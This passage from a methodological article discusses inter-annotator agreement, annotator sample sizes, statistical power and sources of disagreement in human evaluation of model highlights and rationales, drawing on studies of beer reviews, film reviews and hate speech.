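The paper doesn't give a confidence interval for kappa, but we can calculate one. Raw agreement of 0.925 and a kappa of 0.826 imply chance agreement of about 0.57, because 1 − Pe = (1 − 0.925)/(1 − 0.826) = 0.43. The standard error is √(0.925 × 0.075/40)/0.43 = 0.097, so the 95% interval is 0.83 ± 0.19. Its upper end is above 1, the maximum possible kappa, because the normal approximation is poor this close to perfect agreement. A Wilson interval for the 37 agreements out of 40, with chance agreement held fixed, gives a kappa of roughly 0.54 to 0.94. One more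 disagreement would have lowered kappa to about 0.77.

Kappa also depends on the mix of passes and fails in the sample. Liu and colleagues chose features with low, middle and high scores, so there were plenty of both. This is a sensible way to test whether people can tell good explanations from bad ones. But if both annotators had passed 90 percent of the features, the same 92.5 percent agreement would have given a kappa of only 0.58.

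The annotators also chose one of three labels for how a feature's input and output relate: the same concept, a different but connected concept, or no clear connection. They agreed on 70 percent of the features, with a kappa of 0.576 and an interval of about 0.38 to 0.78. The paper calls this agreement "substantial", but it is "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale. The pass decisions are therefore considerably more reliable than the labels, although the same people made both for the same features.

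### What agreement can't show

Two annotators can agree and both be wrong. In the tweet test by Stanik and colleagues, both annotators missed the planted tweet in three of the 200 items. In one of these, the only clue was a hashtag that both overlooked. If we score each answer as right or wrong, these three items count as agreement, and total agreement is 96.5 percent.

Kappa for these right-or-wrong scores is about 0.44, and it is that high only because both annotators failed the same three items. If both had solved them, kappa would have been about −0.02. Researchers should therefore report how often people were right when a test has a known right answer. Agreement is more useful for tests like word marking, where nobody knows the right answer.

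Shared errors are also hardest to notice in those tests. James warns that experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely and still share a bias. For example, two beer experts might both label a sentence about creamy foam as palate because they learned to treat "creamy" as a palate word. Training can have the same effect. If the instructions use "drinkability" as an example of a misfit, agreement on that word shows only that both people read the instructions.

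Errors that follow a pattern usually do more damage than random ones. Reidsma and Carletta tested this with simulated data, so that they knew the true labels. They generated 3,000 items with five possible labels, added errors to imitate a human annotator, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items. They tested it on the other 1,000 against both the annotator's labels and the true ones.

When the errors were random, the network learned to ignore them. It matched the true labels more often than the annotator's labels, so the usual test, which uses the annotator's labels, underestimated its accuracy. When the annotator instead overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and the test counted this as correct. Whether the test then overestimated the network's accuracy depended on kappa and on how strongly the input predicted the true label. With a very strong relationship,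 it did so only when kappa was below about 0.55. With a moderate or strong one, it did so at values between 0.67 and 0.8, which many researchers accept, and with a weak one it could do so even above 0.8.

This applies directly to models that train on human highlights. The beer models train only on star ratings, so they can't learn the annotators' habits in this way. But a patterned error can still favour one model over another. If the annotators label every sentence about carbonation as taste, a model that highlights carbonation for palate loses points on each one, and adding more reviews won't correct this.

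Researchers should therefore look at the disagreements. Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the items on which two annotators disagree and testing whether their labels are related. This doesn't work with just two labels, because in every disagreement one annotator marked the word and the other didn't. Instead, we can compare how many words each annotator marked alone. In the 40-word example, the counts are two and three, which shows no pattern. Counts of zero and five would suggest that one annotator is stricter, although two equally strict annotators would split five disagreements that unevenly about 6 percent of the time.

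The two neurologists in Landis and Koch's example disagreed mostly in one direction. The Winnipeg neurologist considered 33 of the Winnipeg patients certain cases when the New Orleans neurologist considered them only probable, while the reverse happened five times. Their kappa of 0.208 doesn't show the direction of the disagreement.

It also helps to have annotators label some items again after a break. Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, propose comparing agreement between annotators with each annotator's agreement with themselves. If both annotators repeat their own answers but differ from each other, they probably read the question differently. If neither can repeat theirs, the items may be ambiguous or too difficult.

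### Combining two sets of marks

A study that reports one number of misfits has to turn two sets of marks into one. For the 40 words, the rule makes a large difference:

| Rule | Misfits among 40 words |
| --- | --- |
| Both annotators must mark the word | 3 |
| Either annotator may mark it | 8 |
| Each mark counts as half a misfit | 5.5 |
| A third person decides the five disputed words | 3 to 8 |

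The best rule for combining two annotators' marks depends on the kind of errors they make. In the earlier example of 1,000 words with 100 real misfits, suppose each annotator marks 90 percent of the misfits and 10 percent of the good words. Requiring both marks is then clearly better than accepting either. Requiring both gives 90 words, of which 81 are real misfits, while accepting either gives 270 words, of which 99 are real misfits.

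If the annotators are instead cautious, and each marks only 70 percent of the misfits and 1 percent of the good words, requiring both marks finds 49 words, while accepting either finds 109, of which 91 are real misfits. These figures assume that the annotators' errors are independent. If the annotators share habits, their agreement would be weaker evidence of a misfit than the figures suggest. Researchers can find out which situation they are in by planting known misfits and known good words and checking how often each annotator marks them.

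Researchers can also choose the rule based on how they plan to use the marks. Beaver and colleagues deleted the text that reviewers had marked as unnecessary and had a customer service program answer the shortened requests. The answers seemed to improve when more reviewers had to mark text before it was deleted, but requiring all four instead of three added little. Stricter rules also leave much less material. Among requests to a train company, at least one reviewer marked something in 995, and all four did in only 205.

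Some studies avoid the choice by keeping only the items on which both annotators agree. In the 40-word example, this removes the five disputed words and leaves 35 with perfect agreement. But the disputed words are probably the hardest ones. Suppose a program judges 95 percent of the easy words correctly and 50 percent of the disputed ones. Its accuracy is 89 percent on all 40 words, and removing the disputed ones raises that to 95 percent without any change to the program.

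Trautmann (2020), in *Aspect-Based Argument Mining*, had two annotators mark the words that name the main points of arguments on eight topics, such as nuclear energy and school uniforms, and kept only the marks they agreed on. In a first trial, two experts could mark any words, and kappa was 0.538. In a second trial, they chose from a list of candidate phrases, and kappa rose to 0.790. With clearer guidelines and two new annotators, kappa reached 0.874 for the full corpus.

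At least part of this increase comes from making the task narrower. A program built the candidate lists from 44 grammatical patterns, each containing a noun. Lists built the same way for beer reviews would include "thick body" but never "creamy" by itself, so annotators couldn't disagree about "creamy" even if one of them thought it was important.

For the final labels, Trautmann kept only the words that both annotators had chosen. If one person picks "nuclear power plant" and the other picks "power plant", only "power plant" is kept, and Trautmann notes that this favours shorter terms. A model that picks "nuclear" is then counted as wrong on that word, although one annotator picked it too. The kappa of 0.874 measures agreement before this step, and the final labels don't show which words the annotators disagreed on.

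Trautmann reports an F1 of 0.895 for humans, and 0.821 for the best model on new arguments about familiar topics. The human score comes from the second trial, which had different annotators and different arguments, while the models' scores use the merged labels. The gap of about seven points therefore doesn't show how far the models are from human performance on the same task.

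## How many annotators and items a study needs

Agreement figures describe the annotators in a study, but researchers usually want to know how readers in general would judge a model. How well a study can estimate this depends on how many annotators it has and how many reviews or word lists they judge.

### Three sources of error in a score

Suppose annotators read highlighted passages and decide whether each one supports the rating. The model's score is the share of "yes" answers. If someone repeated the study, the score would change for three reasons:

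- The new study would use other passages, and some are easier to accept than others.
- It would use other people, and some are stricter than others.
- Single answers are noisy. Someone may misread a passage, or reject one that equally strict people would accept.

If every annotator judges every item, the three parts add up as follows, for N items and K annotators:

variance of the score = item variance/N + annotator variance/K + residual variance/(N × K)

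The square root of this variance is the standard error, roughly how far the score typically lies from the one we would get with unlimited items and annotators.

This example uses made-up variances of 0.04 for items, 0.01 for annotators and 0.1375 for the residual. They add up to 0.1875, the variance of a yes-or-no answer when 75 percent of answers are "yes". An annotator variance of 0.01 means that annotators' personal averages typically differ from the overall average by about 10 percentage points.

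| Items | Annotators | Answers | Item part | Annotator part | Residual part | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 2 | 60 | 0.0013 | 0.0050 | 0.0023 | 0.093 |
| 300 | 2 | 600 | 0.0001 | 0.0050 | 0.0002 | 0.073 |
| 30 | 15 | 450 | 0.0013 | 0.0007 | 0.0003 | 0.048 |

With two annotators, using ten times as many items only lowers the standard error from 0.093 to 0.073. Even with unlimited items it would stay at 0.071, because adding items doesn't reduce the error that comes from differences between annotators. Using fifteen annotators cuts the standard error by almost half with only 30 items.

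A study with only two annotators also gives little information about how much people differ. If their average scores are 0.70 and 0.80, the estimated standard error is 0.05. The usual 95 percent confidence interval multiplies this by 12.7 instead of the familiar 1.96, because the estimate comes from a single difference. The resulting interval, 0.75 ± 0.64, is too wide to be useful for a score between 0 and 1.

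### Strictness cancels, but leaning doesn't

Most studies compare models, which removes some of the error. If the same people judge both models, a strict annotator lowers both scores and the difference stays the same. But annotators can also have a personal leaning towards one model. Someone who likes long, readable phrases will favour a model that highlights them, while someone else may prefer a few well-chosen words. Here is an invented example with two annotators:

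| | Model A | Model B | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict annotator | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Lenient annotator | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| Lenient annotator who leans towards B | 0.85 | 0.90 | −0.05 |

The first two annotators have different standards but agree on the difference. If the third replaces the second, the average difference drops from 0.10 to 0.025, and adding more items won't fix this.

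Both effects appear in *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), where three raters scored a university chatbot's answers for correctness from 0 to 2. Their averages were 1.14, 1.28 and 1.30, so one rater was a little stricter than the others. Their averages were almost identical when they judged whether answers were grounded in the source documents, so strictness also depends on the question.

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card, Henderson and colleagues estimated strictness and leaning separately in several large sets of ratings of machine-generated text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of strictness ranged from 0 to 0.11. In one set of ratings of summaries, leanings had a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.13, about twice the estimated effect of the model (0.06). With only two annotators, leanings this large could easily decide which model wins.

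In *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, six reviewers scored two systems for correctness. Four favoured system C, by 0.14 to 0.18 points, and two favoured system F, by 0.21 and 0.43. If every answer counts equally, C wins by about 0.04 points. But if the study had used only two of these reviewers and averaged their differences, F would have won with nine of the 15 possible pairs. Five of the six reviewers read reports on different subjects, so some of this variation may come from the questions rather than the reviewers' preferences.

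### Underpowered studies

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers often aim for 80 or 90 percent. Card and colleagues give an example in which 65 percent of all people prefer one system to another. A study with 100 people would detect this preference more than 80 percent of the time, but a study with 25 people would detect it only about 30 percent of the time.

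Card and colleagues also collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 language-processing conference, all using human ratings. In 69 percent of the comparisons, people judged 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of ratings per item was three. Using variances typical of most of their datasets, they found that three workers and 100 items were too few unless the models differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with less variable ratings, detecting a difference of 0.05 on 100 items required at least ten ratings per item.

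Low power hides real differences. It also means that significant results tend to exaggerate the true difference, because only a large observed difference can reach statistical significance in a small study. Readers of published papers mostly see these significant results.

### A power simulation for intruder tests

Hoyle and colleagues used simulated data to decide how many people they needed for their hidden-intruder test. The simulation works as follows:

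1. Give model A 50 topics, each with an even chance of being coherent or incoherent.
2. Give model B 50 topics as well, but four fewer coherent ones.
3. Simulate an answer from every annotator for every topic. For a coherent topic, the annotator finds the intruder with a probability of 0.85, a rough estimate from the data of Chang and colleagues. For an incoherent topic, the probability is 1/6, the same as guessing among six words.
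4. Add up the correct answers for each model and test whether A's share is significantly higher, with a one-tailed test at the 5 percent level.
5. Repeat this many times. The power is the share of repetitions in which the test comes out in favour of A.

They then looked for the number of annotators needed for 90 percent power. In the main text, they report a minimum of fifteen per topic for both the intruder test and a test in which people rate topics from 1 to 3, and conclude that the eight annotators per topic in the original 2009 study were too few. The appendix also gives fifteen for ratings, but 25 for the intruder test.

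We can check this with a normal approximation. If A has 25 coherent topics and B has 21, the expected detection rates are 50.8 and 45.4 percent, a difference of about 5.5 points. The power is then roughly:

| Annotators per topic | Power |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 12% |
| 8 | 45% |
| 15 | 74% |
| 25 | 93% |

The intruder test needs 25 answers per topic, and 15 would give well under 90 percent power. The detection rates Hoyle and colleagues report for individual topics are consistent with 26 answers per topic, so their study probably had enough.

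With two annotators, the observed difference has to exceed about 12 points to be significant. That is more than twice the true difference, so every significant result in favour of A would exaggerate it.

The simulation is optimistic in assuming that all annotators are equally good at finding intruders. It also compares only two particular sets of 50 topics. To claim that one training method is better than the other, researchers would have to account for chance variation in the topics each training run produces. If each topic has an even chance of being coherent, this variation alone gives the difference in detection rates a standard error of 6.8 points, more than the 5.5-point difference we are trying to detect. Adding annotators would not reduce this error, so the researchers would need more topics or, better, several training runs of each model.

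The same approach works for other tests of rationales. For the passages in the first example, researchers could simulate a strictness and a leaning for every annotator, add a difficulty for every passage, and run the planned significance test on the simulated judgments. Choosing realistic values is the hard part. A pilot in which five or six people all judge the same 30 passages gives at least a rough idea of them, and researchers can easily try a range of values around the estimates.

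### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose there is money for 600 answers. With the variances from the first example, the standard error depends strongly on who gives these answers:

| Design | Standard error |
| --- | --- |
| 600 items, all judged by one person | 0.101 |
| 300 items, all judged by the same 2 people | 0.073 |
| 50 items, all judged by the same 12 people | 0.043 |
| 600 items, split among 60 people who judge 10 each | 0.022 |

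If every annotator judges every item, the best number of annotators is √(annotator variance × budget / item variance), or about 12 here. Dividing the items among many annotators is better still, because the study then covers many items and many annotators. With this design, researchers can measure agreement only if some items go to more than one annotator.

Recent papers seem to disagree on whether to collect more labels per item or to label more items. *Don't Label Twice* (2024) proves that spending the whole budget on one label per item is the best way to find the better of two binary classifiers when labels are noisy. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that collecting as many as 100 responses per item can make a comparison more reproducible than collecting fewer responses per item on more items.

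The main reason is that they measure different things. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated comparisons between a model whose answers follow the human distribution and a slightly worse one. They looked for the smallest number of labels at which the difference became significant, for several measures. Accuracy compares the majority answers, while total variation compares the full shares of people behind each answer. These are the results for three datasets at the same level of added noise:

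| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 labels, 1 per item | 1,000 labels, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 labels, 1 per item | 500 labels, 80 per item |
| Offensiveness across 21 countries | 2,500 labels, 2 per item | 1,000 labels, 140 per item |

Labeling as many items as possible is best for measuring accuracy, but many labels per item work better for capturing the full range of opinion. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend more than ten raters per item for this and say the usual three to five are often too few.

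The low budgets in the last column should be read with caution. Five hundred labels at 80 per item cover only about six conversations. Six items are enough in a simulation that draws every item from the same simple distribution, but few people would trust a comparison of rationale models based on six beer reviews. The simulated models also give as many answers per item as there are annotators, whereas a rationale model usually produces one highlight.

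The simulator behind these results also treats every answer as coming from a new person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped this assumption by resampling real annotators along with their answers. In the toxicity data, the same people had rated all the comments in each batch of 20. When the simulation kept these batches together, the number of labels needed for a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500, though it was still best to collect one label per comment. When the measure was the average error in the shares of each answer, the best number of annotators per comment rose from 9 to 20 and the number of labels needed doubled. In the chatbot data, where all 123 raters had judged all 350 conversations, the best number of annotators per conversation for this measure rose from 40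 to 100.

A third goal is to predict how a whole panel would answer. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), the first extra label on an item of emotional speech reduced the prediction error by 0.58 and the second by only 0.22. Spreading a fixed budget evenly over the items beat concentrating it on a few at all 15 budget levels tested.

The number of annotators and reviews a rationale study needs depends on the kind of label. To compute precision against ordinary sentence labels, researchers should cover more reviews and use as many qualified annotators as they can. For soft rationales, they need several annotators per review, because with only two, the share who marked a given piece of text can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

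Having annotators label only a small share of the items in common can save a lot of work. If the two beer experts had shared 200 reviews instead of all 1,000 and split the rest, the same number of labels would have covered 1,800 reviews. The 200 shared reviews, with about nine sentences each, would still have given a good estimate of agreement, though only between two experts.

### Who the annotators are

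The variance formula describes how scores vary around the average for a group of annotators. Adding annotators from the wrong group makes the estimate more precise without making it correct. Fifteen people who know little about beer may well label beer reviews worse than one person who knows a lot.

Authors who act as annotators are cheap, motivated and familiar with the task, but they know what result they hope for. Hiding which model produced a highlight helps, although an author may recognise their own model's style. All the authors are likely to share any bias towards that model, so averaging their judgements won't remove it.

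**Colleagues** have less at stake, especially if they don't know the hypothesis. But they often share the authors' training and assumptions, and may know no more about beer than other people do.

Crowd workers make large panels affordable. Hoyle and colleagues paid about 15 dollars an hour and spent 2,085 dollars on all their surveys, including a pilot. The platform also matters. In the pilot, workers on Prolific agreed with each other more than those on Mechanical Turk did. Crowd workers suit studies of whether ordinary readers find a highlight sensible, but they are less suitable when the text is specialised. One topic in the same study consisted of words about fungi, such as "basidia" and "hyphae". People who knew the words rated it 2.6 out of 3 on average, and people who didn't rated it 2.1.

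Domain experts understand the text, but they are expensive and hard to find, so expert panels are usually small. Experts may also draw distinctions that ordinary readers of a highlight would not.

The best argument for using two trained experts is that training can make the annotator variance very small. Suppose it falls from 0.01 to 0.001, so that each expert's average typically differs from the average across experts by about 3 percentage points, and the residual variance falls to 0.05. Two experts who judge 300 items then have a standard error of 0.027. Fifteen crowd workers with the original variances have a standard error of 0.029 on the same items, but they must give 4,500 answers instead of 600. The beer labels seem to be such a case, since the two experts matched the authors' labels far better than the crowd workers did.

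Other fields offer some support for this. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects published agreement figures for judgements about humour. Almost all the high figures come from trained coders who used a fixed set of definitions, while untrained raters agreed far less on concepts such as sarcasm.

But training doesn't always make annotators agree. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), two experts rated conversations for skills such as conflict resolution. Their kappa was only 0.45 to 0.64, even after several rounds of practice and discussion. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled whether later work had resolved scientific questions, and their kappa was 0.17. According to the paper, this was partly because the instructions didn't define "substantially resolved"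 clearly enough. Researchers should check whether training has made their experts consistent before relying on a panel of two.

High agreement between two experts can't establish that annotator variance is small among experts in general. Having a third expert who trained elsewhere label even 50 of the reviews would be a useful check.

### What two annotators can support

A two-person study can make precise claims about its two annotators. In the example with 300 items, the standard error is 0.073 if we generalise to other people. It falls to 0.019 if we only estimate how the same two people would judge more items of the same kind, because variation between annotators no longer adds to the error. Such a study can therefore support the claim that "these two beer experts accepted 75 percent of the highlights" without supporting the broader claim that "readers accept 75 percent of the highlights".

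Reporting each annotator's results separately shows whether a conclusion depends on who did the rating. Liu and colleagues did this for the two researchers who rated their explanations of features inside language models. The program's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with one researcher's ratings and 0.78 with the other's, and the pass-or-fail decisions matched in 95.0 and 92.5 percent of cases. These results are close, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which of the two researchers' ratings we use. The same may not hold for people without experience in the field.

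Two annotators who prefer the same model are weak evidence of a general preference. If each annotator were equally likely to prefer either model, both would favour the researchers' model one time in four. If a study only counts which model each annotator prefers, it needs at least six annotators, all in agreement, to reach significance in a two-sided test (p = 0.03). Larger differences can justify more confidence, but only if there is outside evidence of how much preferences vary from person to person.

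Two annotators are often enough to find problems. If both notice that a model highlights praise for the taste when it should explain the appearance, other people can check the same passages. Two are also enough for a pilot, or for labels that leave little room for opinion, such as whether a sentence mentions carbonation.

The word-marking test of Antognini and colleagues supports only the claim that their two annotators marked fewer misfits in the masker's lists than in most of the others. Showing that people in general find the masker's words better would require more annotators, and drawing conclusions about the training method would also require word lists from several training runs.

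## When careful annotators disagree about an aspect or a highlight

A beer review in the paper by Lei and colleagues praises the colour and, in the same sentence, mentions "a limited amount of carbonation, from the look of it". One annotator could reasonably label this remark as appearance because the reviewer is looking at the beer, while another could reasonably choose palate because people feel carbonation in the mouth.

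Disagreements like this have three main causes. The instructions may lack a rule that the annotators need, such as whether to go by the sense the reviewer used or by the quality of the beer. The categories may overlap, so that the remark belongs to both. Or the annotators may simply read the words differently, and would do so under any instructions. The labels look the same in all three cases, so researchers have to change the task and see what happens to the disagreement:

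| Suspected cause | What to try | Result if the suspicion is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vague instructions | Add a rule and give it to new annotators | They agree on similar sentences |
| Overlapping categories | Let annotators choose every label that fits | They choose the same set of labels |
| Readers who differ | Have the same people label the items again later | Each repeats their own answer, and they still differ |

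Some disagreements are mistakes, and *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes a dataset, VariErrNLI, designed to detect them. For each of about 500 sentence pairs, four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. They could choose several labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. In a second round, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, supported its label. An annotator who rejects their own earlier explanation probably made a mistake. If the others accept an explanation for a label they didn't choose, the pair probably has more than one reasonable answer. The same check would also work for highlights.

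### Six sets of instructions

Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, tested how much the instructions matter. They had 332 online participants label the same ten film reviews as positive or negative and highlight the words that supported each label. In the first phase, each participant got one of six sets of instructions:

| Version | What to highlight |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | The most important words and phrases that suggest the label |
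| General | As above, but only words that would suggest the same label in other reviews |
| Percentage | As in the baseline, aiming for 10 to 20 percent of the words |
| Percentage with counter | The same, with a running count on the screen |
| Recommendation | The most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see or avoid the film |
| All evidence | All words and phrases that suggest the label |

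The last two versions come from earlier studies. Highlight length did not differ significantly between the versions, although one would expect "all" to produce longer highlights than "the most important". The median participant highlighted between 8.7 and 13.4 percent of the words, depending on the version. Individuals varied much more. With the recommendation instructions, a quarter of the participants highlighted less than 8.8 percent of the words and another quarter highlighted more than 18.2 percent.

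Participants almost always agreed on whether a review was positive, with an alpha close to 1. They agreed much less on the highlights, with an alpha of 0.28 to 0.35 in every version.

Sullivan and colleagues also counted how many people marked each word and correlated these counts between versions. With 18 people per version, the correlations were 0.91 to 0.95. With random groups of three, they were only 0.56 to 0.65. We can check whether the instructions had any effect with the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the correlation between two groups of n people from the correlation r between two individuals:

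correlation between groups = n × r/(1 + (n − 1) × r)

A correlation of 0.60 between groups of three implies that r is about 0.33. If the instructions made no difference, groups of 18 should correlate at about 0.90, and the actual figures are slightly higher. So differences between people seem to explain nearly all the disagreement between the versions. By the same formula, the combined marks of two people would correlate at only 0.50 with those of another two.

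The interface had a larger effect. In the third phase, some participants had to click each word instead of dragging the mouse across several. They highlighted a median of 5.7 percent of the words, against 14.2 percent for those who could drag. When the researchers also asked for "words" instead of "words and phrases", the median was 4.5 percent. Alpha was 0.38 for this last group and 0.29 for the group that had to click but was asked for "words and phrases".

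Much of the difference was in how far a highlight extended. All 18 people in each of these three groups marked "worst" in the phrase "worst movie I have seen". Nine marked the whole phrase when they could drag, three when they had to click, and one when asked to mark "words". If a model highlights the whole phrase, its precision is 100 percent against someone who dragged across all five words and 20 percent against someone who clicked only on "worst". Researchers who publish human highlights should therefore describe the interface as well as the instructions.

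Some reviews contain evidence for both sides. In the second phase, some participants also highlighted words that supported the label they had not chosen. They highlighted a median of 3.5 to 4.8 percent of the words, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.19 to 0.26. In two of the three versions of this task, more than 70 percent of the participants marked at least one word for both sides. For example, "interesting" by itself counts in a film's favour, but it is part of a criticism in "not very interesting".

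The experiment used only ten reviews, and all six sets of instructions were fairly clear. It shows that rewording a reasonable instruction has little effect on agreement, but not how much a missing rule would matter. Changing the instructions from "words and phrases" to "words" did raise agreement, by narrowing the task.

Agreement also means something different when people check highlights instead of producing them. In *Learning to Explain* (2026), two people verified highlights of about three words each, which a language model had written for short sentences from film reviews, and reached an alpha of 0.84. This is far above the figures of Sullivan and colleagues, but accepting "terrible" as a reason is much easier than independently choosing the same words as another annotator in a long review.

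### When a word belongs to several aspects

Better instructions can't resolve every disagreement. In the hotel sentence from Antognini and colleagues, "The room was large, clean, and close to the beach", the word "room" concerns three aspects, so an annotator who may choose only one has to leave out two correct answers.

This lowers the model's score. Suppose the annotator labels the sentence as "room", and a model highlights "room was large" for the room, "clean" for cleanliness and "close to the beach" for location. Every highlight is sensible, but only three of the eight highlighted words count as correct. Precision on this sentence is 100 percent for the room and zero for the other two aspects.

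If the annotator can give the sentence all three labels, all eight words count as correct. But "close to the beach" would also count as a correct highlight for cleanliness, because any word in a sentence with the right label counts. Allowing multiple labels per sentence therefore removes false errors but hides some real ones. Labelling clauses or single words avoids both problems, but it takes more work and leads to more arguments about where a highlight should end.

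Multiple labels also help identify the cause of a disagreement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares forced choice, in which a rater picks one option, with response sets, in which a rater picks every reasonable option. Suppose two annotators both think a sentence fits taste and palate equally well. Under forced choice, they pick one at random and disagree half the time, but with response sets they give the same answer. If one of them considers only taste reasonable and the other only palate, they disagree under both methods, and the response sets show that the disagreement is real.

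An "unclear" option is easier to add but less informative, because people may use it when two aspects fit, when none fits, or when they don't understand the sentence. McAuley and colleagues used a single "ambiguous/irrelevant" label and left the 4 percent of sentences with this label out of their evaluation. The remaining sentences are probably easier to label than the average sentence in a real review. It would be better to offer "more than one aspect", "no aspect" and "can't tell" separately, and to report how often annotators used each.

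Disagreement seems to matter most for palate. Five of the six models in the masker study had their lowest precision on palate, and the masker's precision fell faster for palate than for other aspects when it highlighted more text. Antognini and colleagues cite the website RateBeer as saying that palate is the hardest aspect to rate, but this is weak support because choosing a star rating is a different task from recognising a sentence about palate. Vocabulary shared with other aspects is a more direct explanation. Reviewers mention carbonation when they describe how a beer looks, and they may use "finish" for both taste and feel. McAuley and colleagues give the example of a beer with "stale hops, but a velvety body", which covers both taste and palate. Annotators also labelled less text as palate than as smell or appearance, so there is less palate text for a model to find.

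Correlated ratings are a separate problem. The ratings of different aspects have an average correlation of 71.8 percent for beer and 63.0 percent for hotels. Squaring these figures suggests that one beer rating accounts for roughly half of the variation in another, and one hotel rating for roughly 40 percent. Although hotel ratings are less correlated on average, their most correlated pair reaches 86.5 percent, compared with 73.4 percent for beer.

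A sentence can be easy to label even when aspect ratings are highly correlated. Guests who like the room may usually find it clean as well, but a complaint about stained sheets is still obviously about cleanliness. The correlation is mainly a problem for models. McAuley and colleagues found that "skunky" was among the best predictors of a one-star rating for every aspect, although it clearly describes a smell. Highlighting "skunky" for a low taste rating can therefore count as an error even though the word does predict that rating.

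When McAuley and colleagues trained their model without sentence labels, it tended to merge smell and taste into one aspect, because the two had similar ratings and reviewers used similar words for both. They fixed this by requiring the model to assign at least one sentence to each aspect in every review. The paper reports only the overall agreement between its two experts, not which aspects they confused, so we can't tell whether people have the same difficulty.

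### Highlights from different groups of readers

Readers may also differ in what they consider a reason. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) looked for such differences between six groups of annotators, one for each combination of two age ranges (below 36 and above 37) and three ethnicities (Black, Latino and white). The 744 people left after exclusions each labelled about ten texts and marked the words that supported their answers.

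People who choose different labels will naturally mark different words, so the researchers compared highlights only for texts where all six groups had chosen the same label. They measured the overlap with token F1:

| Dataset | Texts with the same label from all groups | F1 between two groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DynaSent (customer reviews) | 209 of 480 | 0.60–0.67 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 152 of 263 | 0.52–0.64 |
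| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 161 of 500 | 0.41–0.52 |

Annotators marked about 30 percent of the words in these short texts, so two people marking words at random would have an F1 of about 0.3. Agreement on the common-sense questions is therefore not very far above chance, even though everyone had chosen the same answer. For example, one question is where you would find people standing in a line outside. People who choose "bus depot" might do so because of "people standing", "a line outside", or both.

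Young Black annotators had the lowest average agreement with the other groups (0.54), and both white groups had the highest (0.58). Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that what counts as a rationale depends on people's backgrounds. The design can't really establish this, because each text had only one annotator from each group. If young Black annotators also had an average agreement of 0.54 with each other, the result would reflect differences between individuals, not groups. Adding a second annotator from each group on even a hundred texts would allow that comparison.

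The groups are also narrower than their names suggest, because the researchers excluded people whose stated ethnicity didn't match their profile on the recruitment platform. Many of those excluded were Latino participants who identified as white.

Jakobsen and colleagues then compared the groups' highlights with those of 16 language models. On the two sentiment datasets, the models matched older annotators better than younger ones within each ethnicity, except for white annotators on SST-2. The gap between the best- and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054. But the models' average F1 was only 0.29, about what random highlights of the same length would score. At this level, a group can score higher just by marking more words, because that raises the overlap expected by chance. Researchers would have to rule this out before concluding that the models reason more like older people.

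### Majority and graded highlights in hate speech

Muscato and colleagues studied what happens to model scores when annotators disagree about hate speech. Their English dataset, HateXplain, has about 20,000 social media posts with three annotators each. Alpha is 0.42 for the labels (normal, offensive or hate speech) and 0.49 for the highlights. The Portuguese dataset, HateBRXplain, has 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. Two experts labelled them as offensive or not, with an alpha of 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the highlights. The experts agreed more, but they also read different texts and had only two labels to choose from, so the gap doesn't show how much their expertise raised agreement.

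Muscato and colleagues compare two ways of training a model on human highlights, trying each with several kinds of highlights. MRP first learns to predict hidden parts of the highlights, then to classify the posts. SRA learns to classify while adjusting its attention to match the highlights. The SRA results below are in the order IoU F1 / token F1 / AUPRC. The two graded versions differ in the formula that penalises a mismatch.

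| Highlights used in training | English | Portuguese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words marked by a majority | 0.539 / 0.651 / 0.753 | 0.716 / 0.745 / 0.831 |
| Words marked by anyone | 0.484 / 0.612 / 0.764 | 0.321 / 0.556 / 0.763 |
| Randomly sampled words | 0.557 / 0.635 / 0.681 | 0.373 / 0.535 / 0.694 |
| Graded, soft loss | 0.372 / 0.474 / 0.725 | 0.105 / 0.322 / 0.663 |
| Graded, KL loss | 0.530 / 0.681 / 0.798 | 0.429 / 0.655 / 0.814 |

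In English, the version trained on randomly sampled words ranks first on IoU F1, third on token F1 and last on AUPRC. The graded version with KL loss ranks third on IoU F1 and first on the other two. A paper could therefore present either version as the best by choosing which metric to report. In Portuguese, the majority version ranks first on all three metrics.

Across all the English models, IoU F1 and AUPRC had a correlation of 0.01. With only about ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.6, but the two scores clearly can't substitute for each other. The definition of IoU F1 is also inconsistent. The main text describes a threshold of 0.5, while the formula in the appendix has no threshold and would make IoU F1 identical to token F1. The reported IoU F1 and token F1 scores differ, so the reported IoU F1 presumably uses the threshold.

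Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer highlights score better on both kinds of metric. The Portuguese results for SRA don't support this, since majority highlights scored best there even on AUPRC, the metric meant for graded scores. They also trained each model with only one random seed. It isn't clear whether they tested every version against the same human highlights or against the kind it was trained on. In the second case, different versions would be scored against different highlights.

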